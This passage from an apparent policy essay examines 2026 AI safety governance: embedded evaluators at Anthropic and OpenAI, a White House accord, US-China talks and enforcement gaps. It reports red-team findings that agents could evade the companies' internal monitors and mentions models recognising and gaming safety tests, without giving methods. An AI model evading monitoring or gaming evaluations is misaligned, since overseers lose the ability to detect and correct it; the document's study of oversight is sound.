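The US government had already slowed individual models without such tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its models. Enforcement is therefore possible, but companies had few published rules they could use to predict when it would happen.

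### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. The table compares four of the resulting arrangements. Its information on Anthropic comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and its information on OpenAI comes from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) and Mowshowitz's account in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

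| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
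| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, limited to agreed models, periods and questions | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact the evidence for them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI also has agreements with METR and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

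Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they reveal only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

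Mowshowitz is glad the work is happening but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A competitor would want to know this when deciding whether to hold back.

#### What they have found

Evaluators have already found similar weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its researchers spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system and found ways for agents to avoid monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

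METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which had given it access, by suggesting that the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. So access has not made METR simply repeat companies' views, but one disagreement cannot show what it would do if a company threatened to withdraw access.

Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot that assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Meta could take part without accepting Amodei's views on pacing, because the assessment did not require anyone to slow down.

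### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their four promises:

- Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
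- An internal team to make sure that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

The signatories also agreed to meet to set safety standards, and accepted that turning these steps into law might make sense. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding.

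On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a company that does nothing. But a company could meet them all with a lenient auditor and weak standards, and none of them limits how capable a model can be or how fast a company can improve it.

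### Talks between the United States and China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Axios reported at the time that another exchange was due by November.

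An incident channel could be useful even if neither government trusts the other. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and the channel would give the Americans a quick way to explain. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, while they were still building missiles to use against each other. Both governments could benefit from the channel without accepting limits on their own AI, so it does not solve the commitment problem.

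### What happens if somebody cheats

| Arrangement | Who can check it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | OpenAI | Criticism |
| Anthropic's conditional promises | Its staff and board, with outside review in some cases | Staff can report it, and the company must tell the board about serious cases |
| The employees' letter | Nobody needs to | It contains no promise to break |
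| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within the access they have | They can publish their findings, or explain what they could not establish |
| The White House accord | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | No legal penalty, though Congress could respond with a law |
| The US-China talks | Each government, with its own intelligence | The other government might end the talks |

In the game with inspectors, a developer no longer gained by cheating because its rival found out in time and responded. These arrangements might reveal some kinds of cheating, but a rival would usually learn of it from a published report, perhaps months later. They come closest to working when METR has access to two competitors at once, because the same people can compare both companies' precautions.

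### Obstacles to a stronger agreement

The companies have agreed on audits but not on speed, partly because competition law can forbid rivals to limit their products jointly. Exame (2026) reports that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with rivals. Mowshowitz reads the accord as the government's permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. The accord probably makes federal prosecution less likely, but it is voluntary and cannot change the law, so states or private companies could still sue. A shared method of testing models would be easier to defend in court than a shared release date.

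Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the details that show how dangerous a model is may also show a competitor how to build one. The companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which is reasonable given METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Letting evaluators publicly dispute redactions, as METR can at Anthropic, is a sensible compromise because readers learn whether an outsider thinks the missing evidence matters, even though they can't see it.

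They then have to trust the outsider the company has chosen. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly, and that a group of evaluators has argued publicly against such commercial ties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from externally reviewing its risk reports, and Anthropic could apply a similar rule to embedded evaluators. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of the companies' models, as its *Featured Research* discloses. A regulator that assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund would remove most of these conflicts.

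All six companies in the accord are American. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer, so the members may fear losing to a rival outside the agreement. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that they should, and asked in September whether he ought to be jealous if another country were faster to build machines that it also could not control. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's reply about authoritarian states, his argument will persuade only governments that doubt anyone could control a superintelligence.

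### What a shared procedure can and can't settle

People who disagree about the risk can often accept the same conditional rule, because each expects it to impose a different burden. Suppose developers agree to delay any model by six months if it fails a certain safety test. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of failure expects an average delay of less than four days, while someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects more than three months and welcomes it. Zuckerberg and Huang should expect little delay from such a rule if they are as confident in ordinary engineering as they say.

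The rule works only if both sides accept the test. A pass won't reassure someone who thinks dangerous models can recognise tests. The two sides could still agree on who runs the tests and how to check whether models are gaming them. They also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and each side's answer depends partly on how much it values what superintelligence might bring.

Inspections can replace some of the trust that rivals lack. Amodei and Altman do not need to like each other's companies if METR can tell each of them what the other is doing. But inspections do not settle who should have authority, since somebody must choose the inspectors and decide what happens when a company fails an inspection. If the companies make these decisions themselves, they will already have settled that question against the people who object to their power.

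Procedures are least helpful for deciding which goal to pursue. People who want permanent human control and people who would welcome AI successors can agree today that agents should not break into other people's computers, that evaluators should see models before release, and that developers should avoid irreversible steps for a few years. But a rule that lets developers continue once a model is safe enough rests on the assumption that they should eventually continue. Someone who wants nobody ever to build superintelligence could accept that rule as better than a race, but would still have to oppose building superintelligence when the rule allowed it.
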